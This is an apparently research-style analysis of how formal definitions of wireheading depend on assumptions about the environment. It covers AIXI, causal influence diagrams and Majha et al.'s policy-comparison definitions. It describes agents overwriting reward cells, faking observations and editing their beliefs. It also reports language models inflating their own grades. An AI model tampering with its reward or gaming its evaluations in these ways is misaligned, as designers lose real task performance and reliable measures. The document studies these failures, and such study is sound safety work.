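# Environment assumptions in formal definitions of wireheading for embedded agents

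## Basic terms for agents, environments and wireheading

Wireheading is behaviour in which an agent gets high reward by interfering with the process that produces or measures its reward, instead of doing the task. The name comes from neuroscience, where Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain*, found that rats would work, for example by pressing a lever, to receive electrical stimulation in reward-related brain regions. The usual machine example is a cleaning robot. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, imagine one that receives more reward the less dirt it observes and stores this reward as a number in its memory. If the robot can inspect and modify itself while it runs, it can find that number and change it to the highest value, getting maximum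 reward while the floor stays dirty.

Wireheading is a problem for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximise a reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) argues that reinforcement learning works badly for generally intelligent agents because it gives them an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor.

Most people recognise the robot's trick when they see it, but it is harder to write a definition that picks out only this trick. Much of the difficulty lies in what the definition assumes about the environment, meaning whatever turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards. Different definitions may require a reward that differs from its measurement, a fixed boundary between agent and world, or rewards that favour some ways of behaving over others, and not every environment has these features.

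### The interaction loop

Most of the formal work starts from the same turn-based exchange. At step t the agent sends an action a_t to the environment, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. For the robot, the action might be a motor command, the observation a camera frame, and the reward a number between 0 and 1. The history before step t, written ae_<t, is the sequence a_1 e_1 … a_(t−1) e_(t−1).

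A policy π is a rule that gives the next action, or a distribution over actions, for each history. This includes histories that never occur in a given environment, so two different policies can produce identical behaviour there.

The return is the weighted sum of rewards γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + …. The weights have a finite sum, so bounded rewards give a finite return even if the interaction never ends. The value V^π(ae_<t) is the expected return from the history ae_<t onwards for an agent that follows policy π. A rational agent in this framework follows the policy with the highest value.

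This is a problem, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. A robot that always cleans and averages 0.5 per step has a value of 5. A robot that immediately overwrites its memory cell with a 1 and keeps it there has a value of 10. Cleaning for one step and overwriting afterwards gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, which is still less than overwriting immediately.

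Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a general version. Suppose that some manipulating action yields the maximum reward of 1 in every state, and that no honest action yields more than r_task < 1 on average. Then every optimal policy manipulates at once, whatever the discount rate, because an honest step gives up at least 1 − r_task in average reward and no later reward can make up for it. The result doesn't cover a robot that must first spend an hour hunting for the right memory address, because manipulation doesn't yield the maximum reward in every state.

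### Three ways to model the environment

One option is to treat the environment as a deterministic program q. A universal machine U, which can run any program, takes q and a sequence of actions and outputs the percepts: e_<m = U(q, a_<m). Any uncertainty is about which program the agent is facing. The formalism doesn't label anything between the actions and the percepts, so a line of q may correspond to the robot's memory cell without being identified as such.

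A Markov decision process (MDP) has a state S_t, a transition function T(s' | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state. In the basic version, the agent sees the state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) lists the assumptions behind this model. The world has time steps with a well-defined state and action at each, the agent can freely select its actions, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. The paper suggests that the state for a robot vacuum cleaner might be the position of dirt and blocking objects in the house. For an agent acting in the world at large, it might be the state of the entire universe. The modeller chooses what the state includes, and a state that records only dirt and furniture cannot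 represent a memory cell.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not see the state. It receives an observation o with probability O(o | s', a), where s' is the new state and a is the action that led to it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence. The robot with a camera, for example, cannot see under the sofa, so it has to act on its history.

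Africa and Ting use a POMDP to separate honest actions from manipulation. They call an action "task-focused" if it influences observations only by changing the state, so that O(o | s', a) = O(o | s'). Vacuuming, for example, changes the camera image because it changes the carpet. They define wireheading as picking an action that is not task-focused in order to exploit the link between state and observation. Whether this definition covers taping over the lens, which looks like a clear case of wireheading, depends on how the modeller describes the state. Tape stays where the robot puts it, so a careful modeller would include "tape on lens" in the state. Taping then affects the image only through the state, which makes it task-focused.

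### AIXI

Theorists often use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, when they need an exactly specified agent. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program and gives every program q a weight of 2^(−l(q)), where l(q) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI drops the programs whose output conflicts with the history, predicts future percepts with the rest, and follows the policy with the highest value. No computer can run it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is optimal for the class of lower semicomputable environments (roughly, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below) but is not itself in that class. AIXI's class of possible environments may therefore not include a world that contains a second AIXI.

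### Agents outside and inside the world

AIXI is the standard example of a dualistic agent, one that is outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed action and observation channels. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist because events in the environment never overwrite its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons.

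The cleaning robot would be dualistic if its software ran on a distant computer that nothing in the house could affect. The computer would send motor commands, receive camera frames and calculate the reward. The robot could rearrange the house freely, but no sequence of motor commands could alter the memory cell.

A partially embedded agent can reach some of its own parts, such as the reward signal, the sensors or the stored beliefs, while the rest stays outside the environment. An example is a robot whose memory cell is on a circuit board in its body, within reach of its gripper, while its decision-making software runs on a distant computer. One formal definition of wireheading compares the policies available to partially embedded agents with those available to a dualistic agent. Majha and colleagues study a spectrum of partially embedded agents because they expected partial embedding to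 be less confusing than full embedding but still instructive. They acknowledge that, with this choice, their diagrams still assume objective action and observation channels.

An embedded agent is entirely part of its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists four features of such agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. If the robot carries its own processor around the house, a leaking pipe can alter its program without ever appearing on camera. The robot cannot store a complete model of the house, because its memory is part of the house. It also becomes unclear what "choose the best action" means. A dualistic agent feeds actions into a function and compares the results, but the embedded robot's action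 is a fact about the house, and only one action ever takes place.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, represent an embedded agent as an automaton, a small machine with inputs, an internal state and outputs, which the environment's own dynamics simulate. They prove that the automaton is equivalent to the familiar picture of a policy with memory acting on a POMDP if the region of the world that determines its internal state over some number of steps is the same as its input region. For the robot, this means that anything that can change its internal state must come in through its sensors. The leaking pipe breaks this condition, and so does a gripper that can open the robot's own casing, which is the case that matters for wireheading.

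### Four things that people call reward

The cleaning robot's implemented reward function is the physical or software object that computes its reward, such as a short program that turns a dirt count into a number. The dirt count is the function's input. The output that reaches the agent is the observed reward, or reward signal. The intended reward is what the designer wants the robot to earn, and it depends on the actual state of the floor. The intended reward isn't stored anywhere on the robot, so a formal model has to add it explicitly.

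Everitt and colleagues write the observed reward as R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t) and the intended reward as R*_t = R(S_t; Θ_*). Both use the same general formula. The parameter Θ_* describes the intended reward function, and Θ_t describes the one implemented at time t, which the agent's actions may change. Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process, and divide it into tampering with the implemented function and tampering with its input. Rewriting the dirt-count program is function tampering, and feeding it a false count is input tampering. They also classify edits to the program's output, such as the overwritten memory cell, as function tampering, whereas Majha and colleagues treat the signal as a separate target of tampering.

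### Wireheading and gaming

A reward can also fail when the agent tampers with nothing. Majha and colleagues describe an AI that was supposed to play a boat race but learned to circle one spot, collecting the same reward repeatedly instead of heading for the finish line. The AI altered neither the reward function nor the input. The function poorly specified what the designers wanted, and exploiting such a flaw is usually called specification gaming. A robot that earns reward per gram of dirt collected could do the same by emptying its bag onto the carpet and collecting the dirt again.

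Researchers disagree on how wireheading and specification gaming relate. Majha and colleagues conjecture that they are the only two kinds of misalignment. Africa and Ting class wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, their broader term for exploiting loopholes, but stress that the remedies differ. A gamed reward needs better specification, while wireheading calls for an architecture in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering, yet describe input tampering as a variety of gaming in which false input fools the reward function. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and input tampering is the hardest case to classify as either wireheading or gaming.

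*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) includes both exploits in one experiment. The agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small gridworld, and it earns extra reward for relieving internal "needs" that build up over time. Picking up the key relieves a need, so the agent can earn more reward by dropping the key and picking it up again, which Metoyer calls farming. It can also press a button that resets the needs directly, which Metoyer counts as wireheading. Agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it.

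This result was not optimal under the reward. The needs can contribute at most 0.75 per episode, however the agent behaves, and on all 200 sampled layouts Metoyer found a route to the goal with a higher total reward. The best policy interferes with its reward by pressing the button once or twice, but it also finishes the task. Similarly, when Africa and Ting trained a language model, Mistral-7B, on grades that it gave itself, it inflated the grades and still got 75% of its arithmetic right. A formal definition of wireheading has to either include or exclude such cases.

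### Reading a causal influence diagram

Several definitions rely on causal influence diagrams, which are graphs, without loops, of what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow into a circle or diamond means causal influence. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows the value at the arrow's start when it decides.

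Take three nodes: the robot's action A, the state of the floor S, and the observed reward R.

A → S → R

The robot can affect the floor and the floor can affect the reward, so influencing the floor may be an instrumental goal, a means of getting reward. If we delete the arrow from A to S, no path leads from the action to the reward, and the robot has no such goal. An arrow shows only that an influence is possible, since the reward function might return the same number for every state of the floor. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals.

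Adding an arrow directly from A to R puts the memory cell within the robot's reach and gives it a second route to reward, which bypasses the floor. The diagram is the same whether or not overwriting the cell yields more reward than cleaning, because it omits the probabilities and reward values. If cleaning works 80% of the time and a clean floor gives a reward of 1, cleaning yields 0.8 on average. An overwrite that always succeeds yields 1, which is more than cleaning. An overwrite that succeeds half the time, and otherwise gives nothing, yields only 0.5 on average.

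### What "well defined" requires

To call a definition of wireheading well defined is to make three demands on it together, and each can fail separately.

- **The objects it names exist in the model.** A standard MDP has a single reward function and nothing that represents a separate, modifiable implementation, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that one cannot determine reward function tampering there.
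- **The model fixes the verdict.** In one of their gridworlds, stepping on a certain tile changes how much reward a rock brings, which is tampering if the tile represents the reward function and an ordinary move if it is just part of the floor (where the agent itself ends is also in dispute).
- **It counts neither every case nor none.** If the implemented reward function already gives the maximum in every state, a definition that requires a gain in reward finds no wireheading at all, even in a robot that spends the day overwriting its memory.

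## Wireheading defined by comparing dualistic and embedded agents

Majha and colleagues presented their definition of wireheading at an AI safety workshop in Macao in August 2019. They start from AIXI, a dualistic agent whose actions affect only the world outside it, and let those actions affect more and more of the agent's own parts. Roughly, an agent is vulnerable to wireheading if being able to affect its own parts makes it behave differently from a dualistic agent. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to write down the intended reward, which later causal definitions include explicitly in the diagram.

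### From embedded percepts to embedded beliefs

The comparison uses a series of causal graphs, adapting a method from Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). The modeller draws a node for everything that the agent's actions can change, then asks whether the agent could change it inappropriately. In each graph, a green arrow from the action a_t to the state s_t represents the influence that the designer intends. The state covers every aspect of the world that has no node of its own. Red arrows from the action to other nodes represent unintended influence, and a dashed red arrow represents unintended influence that the agent has no reason to use.

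The simplest graph embeds only the percept. The state produces an observation o_t and a reward r_t, and red arrows run from the action directly to both. The cleaning robot has a reason to tamper with the reward signal, because overwriting the memory cell that holds it raises the reward whatever the floor looks like. It has no such reason to tamper with the observation, because the reward here comes from the state and a doctored camera image would leave it unchanged.

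The next graph adds a human designer, who writes an initial reward function R_0 and an initial observation function O_0. R_0 maps states to rewards, and O_0 maps states to distributions over observations. Both functions can change later:

R_t = f_R(R_(t−1), s_t, a_t)

O_t = f_O(O_(t−1), s_t, a_t)

Since a_t appears in both equations, the robot can rewrite the program that computes its reward so that every state yields the maximum. It can also rewrite its camera software, but this gains it no reward because O_t does not affect r_t. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report separates the reward function from the reward signal because corrupting the signal affects only the current reward, while corrupting the function may have a lasting effect.

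The equations don't quite match the drawing here. Majha and colleagues write the reward as r_t = f_r(ao_(1:t), R_t, s_t), where ao_(1:t) includes the observations that are disconnected from the reward in the drawing. If the reward did depend on these observations, the robot would already have a reason to tamper with its images.

In practice a reward program cannot read the floor directly and has to use a sensor. The third graph therefore sets r_t = R_t(o_t), which gives the agent a reason to produce o_max, the observation with the highest reward. The agent can tamper with the signal so that all its future percepts show o_max, as the robot would by feeding a stored picture of a clean floor into the video cable. It can also rewrite the observation function so that O_t(s) = o_max for every state s, as the robot would by reprogramming the camera to return that picture. Everitt and Hutter's 2018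 report similarly describes a hypothetical surveillance agent that is rewarded for low crime and short-circuits its cameras so that they record none.

The last graph follows Bill Hibbard's suggestion to reward the agent according to its model of the world instead of its observations. An update function B_t turns the history into a belief b_t about the current state, and the reward is r_t = R_t(b_t). A robot that loses reward for seeing dirt can avoid the loss by closing its eyes. If it instead loses reward for believing there is dirt, closing its eyes doesn't help, as long as it updates its beliefs sensibly.

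Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what this protects against. Suppose the reward equals the robot's probability that the floor is clean, currently 0.2. A covered camera shows black whether the floor is clean or dirty, so covering it leaves the belief at 0.2. Now suppose the robot holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens, and that a genuine camera image like this would be nine times as likely if the floor were clean as if it were dirty. If the robot treats the image as genuine, its belief rises to about 0.69. If it takes its own action into account, it should realise that the photograph looks the same whatever the floor's state, and its belief stays at 0.2. But if the robot can edit the memory that holds the belief, it can set the value to 1 and receive the maximum reward.

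This edit is the fifth unintended arrow. The sixth points to the update function, which the robot could replace with a subroutine that always returns the most rewarding belief. Majha and colleagues say that exact Bayesian updating seems to rule out such influence, but they are unsure whether this is right. Judging from the numbers, it seems not to be, because a correct rule for forming beliefs doesn't protect the place where the agent stores them. In their 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter found another gap in Hibbard's argument. They proved a version of the argument under an added assumption, and showed that without this assumption an agent with a utility function over states may still delude itself.

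The table shows where the agent has a reason to use each unintended arrow. A dash means that the graph has no such node.

| Unintended arrow from the action to | Percepts embedded | Functions embedded | Reward from observations | Reward from beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward signal r_t | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Reward function R_t | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Observation o_t | No | No | Yes | If it misleads the update |
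| 4. Observation function O_t | – | No | Yes | If it misleads the update |
| 5. Belief b_t | – | – | – | Yes |
| 6. Belief update function B_t | – | – | – | Yes |

The "no" entries cover only gains from faking an observation. For a single decision, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) states that a diagram allows an agent to benefit from controlling a node only if, after the modeller removes information links that are useless for the decision, a directed path leads from that node to the reward. The path may run through the decision. In the paper's example, a system that recommends calorie intake benefits from better firmware in a fitness tracker, because a more accurate step count leads to better recommendations. The cleaning robot's observation likewise informs its next action, which affects the floor and the next reward. The robot therefore has a reason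 to wipe its lens even in the graphs where it gains nothing from faking an image.

The "yes" entries depend on how the agent evaluates its plans. AIXI predicts its future reward signals and adds them up, so it benefits from tampering with the signal or the reward function. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report describes an alternative called simulation optimisation, in which the agent predicts future observations and scores them with its current reward function. Future changes to the reward function or signal don't affect this score, so the agent gains nothing from them, but it can still gain by corrupting its observations.

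### Three demands and five definitions

Majha and colleagues require a definition of wireheading to apply to all models of intelligence and all degrees of embedding, and to hold in every environment in which the agent can act. They also require it to refer to the agent's policy instead of its reward or value function, because they ultimately care about behaviour. They add that an agent that acts only on the state does not wirehead.

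For an environment program q, let Π(q) be the set of all possible policies. The definitions are then as follows.

- **Definition 1, dualistic agent.** The agent's action a_t has no causal arrow to any node other than the state s_t. The dualistic agent's set of policies is Π_D(q).
- **Definition 2, partially embedded agent.** The agent is not dualistic. Its set of policies is Π_P(q).
- **Definition 3, non-simple environment.** Π(q) ≠ Π_D(q) and Π(q) ≠ Π_P(q).
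- **Definition 4, wirehead-vulnerable agent.** The agent is partially embedded, and Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q) in every non-simple environment q.
- **Definition 5, strongly wirehead-vulnerable agent.** The agent is partially embedded, and Π_D(q) ∩ Π_P(q) = ∅ in every non-simple environment q.

Definition 3 excludes environments in which either kind of agent has every possible policy in its set. Majha and colleagues don't specify whether this set contains the policies an agent could follow or those it would choose, although in their abstract they describe agents that "choose to behave differently" from dualistic ones.

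Suppose an environment allows three policies, "clean", "idle" and "overwrite". If Π_D(q) = {clean} and Π_P(q) = {clean, overwrite}, the environment is non-simple and the sets differ but overlap, which fits Definition 4 but not Definition 5. If Π_P(q) = {overwrite} instead, the sets have nothing in common, which fits both. An agent must meet a definition's condition in every non-simple environment, so if the two sets are equal in even one, the agent does not count as wireheading, even if it tampers in all the others.

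According to Majha and colleagues, a wirehead-vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead, while a strongly vulnerable one always does. They say it is unclear how to tell the two classes apart reliably. Both labels apply to agents, and none of the five definitions identifies a particular act as wireheading. Majha and colleagues do that only in a remark after Definition 4, where they say that an embedded agent that acts on non-state nodes is wireheading and that its policy necessarily differs from the dualistic agent's.

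By this standard, a robot that improves its own camera software is wireheading. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may wrongly include desirable cases like this. They also consider an agent that repairs a reward function its designer got wrong, but find it hard to see why it would do this without a human involved. They find it more plausible that an agent would improve its observation function, because better data would help it achieve its goals. Letting an agent correct such mistakes gives it more room to improve itself but makes it less predictable, which they see as a trade-off.

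### The blue tile experiments

Majha and colleagues used AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator that Aslanides (2016) introduced in *AIXIJS*, to illustrate four of the six arrows. The simulator approximates AIXI with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures up to a fixed number of steps ahead, called the planning horizon.

The agent moves around a square grid that contains walls, empty tiles and a dispenser, which gives a large reward with some probability. Each move carries a small penalty, and bumping into a wall carries a larger one. The agent knows the whole layout except where the dispenser is. Aslanides's wireheading demo adds a blue tile that modifies the agent's sensors so that every later percept contains the largest reward feasible in JavaScript, about 10^16.

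Aslanides's agent, which planned six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile came within range, then went straight to it. Every action afterwards brought the same maximal reward, so the agent had no reason to do anything useful. It headed for the tile without ever having stepped on it, which suggests its model already included the tile's effect. The demo therefore shows that a planner takes a shortcut it knows about, which is easier than discovering one.

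Majha and colleagues used grids from 7×7 to 20×20 and four versions of the tile:

- **Reward signal:** the original tile, which replaces the signal with the maximum number.
- **Reward function:** the tile rewrites the function so that every state maps to the maximum reward.
- **Observation:** the tile replaces all future percepts, so that the agent appears to be surrounded by reward dispensers wherever it goes.
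- **Observation function:** the tile rewrites the function so that every location looks like one with a dispenser.

The paper reports that the simulated agent wireheaded as the graphs predicted. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead, but sufficiently powerful ones took it consistently once the planning horizon was long enough. The paper gives no success rates, numbers of runs or horizon lengths, so these results are demonstrations rather than measurements. The simulations include no tile that alters the agent's beliefs or its belief update function.

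A longer horizon may not be enough by itself. Aslanides found that increasing the horizon alone did little for an agent's performance in ordinary gridworlds, because the number of samples needed for accurate planning grows exponentially with it. With five possible actions, there are 15,625 six-step plans and almost 9.8 million ten-step plans, while the default budget was 600 samples.

The two observation tiles also raise the question of how the program computes reward. In Aslanides's gridworld, the agent observes only whether the neighbouring tiles are walls. A dispenser looks just like an empty tile, and the agent recognises it by the reward. Seeing dispensers everywhere can raise the reward only if the program computes reward from observations, and Majha and colleagues do not describe how their version does this.

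Africa and Ting later ran a more controlled test of a single arrow, the one from a model's own grade to its reward. They compared language models that received their own grades as reward with others that still graded themselves but were rewarded according to an external evaluation. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles with its own grade as the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92, compared with about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward. The arrow therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest is overconfidence that appears without it. The gridworld demonstrations provide no comparable measure of an arrow's effect.

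### One program, two causal graphs

Definitions 3 to 5 refer to an environment by its program q, but Definition 1 refers to arrows. Two invented environments show that a program's inputs and outputs do not determine the arrows.

Suppose the cleaning robot has two commands, "sweep" and "boost". It has no camera, so its observation never changes, and the floor becomes completely dirty again after each step. In the scrubbing program, "boost" runs a powerful brush that cleans the whole floor. In the forging program, "boost" leaves the floor alone and writes a 1 into the reward cell.

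| Command | Reward in both programs | Floor in the scrubbing program | Floor in the forging program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 0.5 | Half clean | Half clean |
| Boost | 1 | Fully clean | Dirty |

Every sequence of commands produces the same percepts in both programs. In the scrubbing program, the action affects the reward only through the floor, so the robot is dualistic. In the forging program, the action also affects the reward signal directly, which makes the robot partially embedded. The policy "always boost" earns the maximum reward in both programs, but it is excellent cleaning in the scrubbing program and wireheading in the forging program.

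AIXI could never find out which of these programs it was in, because any history that fits one program also fits the other. If the scrubbing program is 100 bits long and the forging program is 103, AIXI gives the scrubbing program eight times as much weight, and experience never changes that ratio.

Reading the code to see how the programs differ internally helps the modeller only if the code contains a recognisable floor and a recognisable reward cell. A shorter program could return 0.5 for "sweep" and 1 for "boost" without representing a floor. Its only arrow would run directly from action to reward, so the robot would count as partially embedded under Definition 1 even though the program contains nothing to tamper with.

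The causal graph is therefore an extra assumption, which must come from knowledge of how the system works, and that knowledge can be wrong. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* mentions that the right sequence of moves can make the Super Mario game environment run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to hack its reward. A designer who drew the graph from the rules of the game would have left out the arrow for this influence.

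The need for a graph also weakens the case for requiring a definition based on policies. "Always boost" is the same rule from histories to actions in both programs, so the claim that an embedded agent that tampers must follow a different policy fails if environments are identified only by their inputs and outputs. Attaching a graph to q settles which agent is dualistic, but it complicates the comparison. If we delete the direct arrow from the forging program, "boost" yields 0 instead of 1. The robots with and without the arrow then face programs with different outputs, whereas Definition 4 compares their policies in the same q.

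Even a complete graph would depend on Majha and colleagues' assumption of objective action and observation channels. Everitt and Hutter add in their 2018 report that the method also assumes an objective time, and they warn of subtle errors if the agent defines the channels or time differently from its designer. For example, the designer may count only motor commands as the robot's actions, while electrical noise from its processor disturbs the reward circuit. The robot's computation then affects its reward, but no arrow from a_t represents this effect.

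The graphs also have no node for a policy that can change. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report includes one, with the equation π_(t+1) = f_π(π_t, s_t, a_t), so an action can change the rule that selects later actions. Without this node, the robot's decision-making program is part of the state, which covers everything the other nodes leave out. A robot that could rewrite this program but no other part of itself would count as dualistic under Definition 1.

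## The non-simple condition and the cases it excludes

Majha and colleagues restrict their test to non-simple environments, in which neither agent's policy set equals the set of all policies. How much this excludes depends on which policies belong to an agent's set, and the paper supports two readings. It calls Π(q) the set of all "possible" policies, which suggests that Π_D(q) and Π_P(q) contain every policy each agent could follow. But the abstract describes how agents "choose" to behave, and the paper's formula for AIXI selects the policy with the highest value, which suggests that the sets contain only the policies each agent would choose.

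### Available policies and optimal policies

Suppose the sets contain every policy an agent could follow. The cleaning robot has a list of commands, and any rule that maps histories to commands is a policy. If the designer moves the memory cell out of the gripper's reach, the command that used to overwrite the cell does nothing, but the robot can still issue it. The dualistic robot can therefore follow every policy, so Π_D(q) = Π(q) and the environment is simple.

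Suppose the designer also deletes the useless command. The dualistic robot then has fewer policies, but the partially embedded robot can follow every policy that either robot can. Π_P(q) therefore equals Π(q), and the environment is simple again. Every environment is simple as long as the robot fully controls its own commands, but an environment that rewrites the agent's policy might not be.

There is then nothing to check under Definitions 4 and 5, and a claim about "each" member of an empty set is automatically true. Every partially embedded agent would therefore count as strongly wirehead-vulnerable, even one whose reward stays the same whatever it does.

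The definitions have more content if the sets contain optimal policies. Π_D(q) then contains the policies with the highest value after the modeller deletes the unintended arrows, and Π_P(q) contains those with the highest value while the arrows are in place. An environment is simple if all policies have the same value in at least one of these two versions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two such environments: "heaven", which pays a reward of 1 forever, and "hell", which pays 0 forever. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a reward function as trivial on a set of policies if they all have the same value. In these terms, an environment is non-simple if its reward is non-trivial both with and without the unintended arrows.

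The optimal reading requires the agent to know q. AIXI doesn't know q, so it follows the same policy in every environment. If a dualistic and a partially embedded AIXI have the same prior and formula, they also have the same policy, and comparing what they would choose can never reveal a difference.

An agent's beliefs can also make every environment look simple. Leike and Hutter prove this for an AIXI that cares only about its first m steps. They modify the universal machine so that each program comes with a string of m bits that scrambles the first m actions. All such strings get equal weight, so on average the agent predicts the same percepts whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. They call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. With another contrived prior, AIXI expects to go to hell if it ever deviates from some fixed policy, so it follows that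 policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. A robot with this prior could ignore a memory cell within easy reach because it expects to go to hell if it touches the cell. The rest of this analysis therefore takes "optimal" to mean optimal in q itself.

### A common list of actions and observations

Two policy sets are comparable only if their members are the same kind of object. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent relative to an interface, which is a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. The agent is a function from histories of these actions and observations to distributions over the actions. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) notes that an agent can interact with any environment that has the same interface.

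Suppose the dualistic robot has the commands "work" and "idle", and the partially embedded robot has a third command, "tamper". Their interfaces differ, so their policies are functions with different inputs and outputs. Strictly speaking, Π_D(q) ∩ Π_P(q) would then be empty even if both robots cleaned all day.

The remedy is to give both robots all three commands and let the third do nothing unintended when the arrows are gone. Metoyer's experiment has this structure, since its tampering action, "done", is the last of the gridworld's seven actions and has no effect in the unmodified tasks. Both agents must also share one list of possible percepts. Aslanides's blue tile gives a reward of about 10^16, so the list must include that number even for an agent that can never receive it.

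Interactions with more than one step create a further problem, because an optimal policy in Leike and Hutter's sense must achieve the highest value after every history. In a two-step house where work yields 0.8 per step, idling yields 0.2 and overwriting the cell yields 0.5, both robots should work twice. But the history "tamper, 0.5" cannot occur without the unintended arrow, so the dualistic robot's policy can specify any action after it. A policy that would idle after this history could be in Π_D(q) but not in Π_P(q), and the sets would differ even though the robots behave identically. One can avoid this by judging policies only by their value at the start, or by comparing them only on what *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* calls realizable histories, the ones that a given agent and environment can produce with non-zero probability.

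A shared interface does not determine where the reward cell is located. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that agents and environments are symmetric under this kind of definition, because swapping the action and observation sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. A causal graph is still needed to show what influences what.

### A one-step choice

A single choice between three commands is enough to test the definitions. The calculations here are not in Majha and colleagues' paper, and the numbers are invented. Rewards are listed in the order work, idle, third command. The third command is "tamper" in every row except the last, where it repairs a sensor.

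| Case | Rewards without the arrows | Rewards with the arrows | Π_D(q) | Π_P(q) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 1) | {work} | {tamper} | Disjoint |
| All commands equal without the arrows | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | All | {tamper} | Excluded as simple |
| All commands equal with the arrows | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | {work} | All | Excluded as simple |
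| Tampering pays as much as work | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0.8) | {work} | {work, tamper} | Overlapping |
| Tampering pays less than work | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) | {work} | {work} | Equal |
| Work also overwrites the signal | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (1, 0.2, 0) | {work} | {work} | Equal |
| Third command repairs a sensor | (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.2, 0.9) | {work} | {repair} | Disjoint |

These results also hold if the robot can choose at random. Choosing randomly among commands that tie for the highest reward is also optimal, and giving any other command a chance of being chosen lowers the expected reward.

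In the base case, the definitions work as intended. The dualistic robot does its task, the partially embedded robot tampers, and the two sets do not overlap.

When every command pays 0.5 without the arrows, the partially embedded robot has an obvious reason to tamper, because it can't get more than 0.5 any other way. The definitions exclude this house because the dualistic robot has no preference among the commands. If work paid 0.501 instead, the house would be non-simple and the sets would be disjoint, so a reward difference of 0.001 changes the verdict.

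One defence of this exclusion is that tampering does the designer no harm if the designer really gets the same benefit whatever the robot does. Skalse and colleagues' definition has the same consequence. It calls two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A constant reward function gives every policy the same value, so it is unhackable with respect to any other. But this defence holds only if the reward without the arrows is the intended reward. If the robot always gets 0.5 because its dirt sensor is jammed, how clean the floor is still depends on what the robot does, and a robot that always tampers never cleans.

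The house where everything gives a reward of 1 resembles what Aslanides's agent faces after stepping on the blue tile, when every later action brings the same maximal reward. An environment that starts at this point is simple, so the definitions don't cover a robot whose reward signal is already stuck at the maximum, even though it no longer has any reason to clean.

Definition 3 also excludes more than Definition 4 needs. If only one of the two sets contains every policy, the sets differ, so the environment would meet Definition 4's condition even without the exclusion. The exclusion matters to Definition 4 only when both sets contain every policy. Definition 5 does need the wider exclusion, because a set that contains every policy always overlaps the other set.

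If tampering yields 0.8, the partially embedded robot is indifferent between working and tampering, and the sets of optimal policies partly overlap. At 0.81 the sets are disjoint, and at 0.79 they are equal, so all three results occur within a range of 0.02. Skalse and colleagues consider sets of policies whose value is within some ε of the highest, which would help a little here. With ε = 0.05, the sets overlap whenever tampering yields between 0.75 and 0.85, but the result still changes abruptly at the ends of that range.

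Overlap can also arise without such a coincidence. Africa and Ting represent a language model's action as a pair: an answer and the grade the model gives itself. When reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the optimal policies give a correct answer and any grade. When reward equals the grade, they give any answer and the top grade. The two sets share the policies that give a correct answer and the top grade, so this setup satisfies Definition 4's condition but not Definition 5's. The shared policies are also honest, since a correct answer deserves the top grade.

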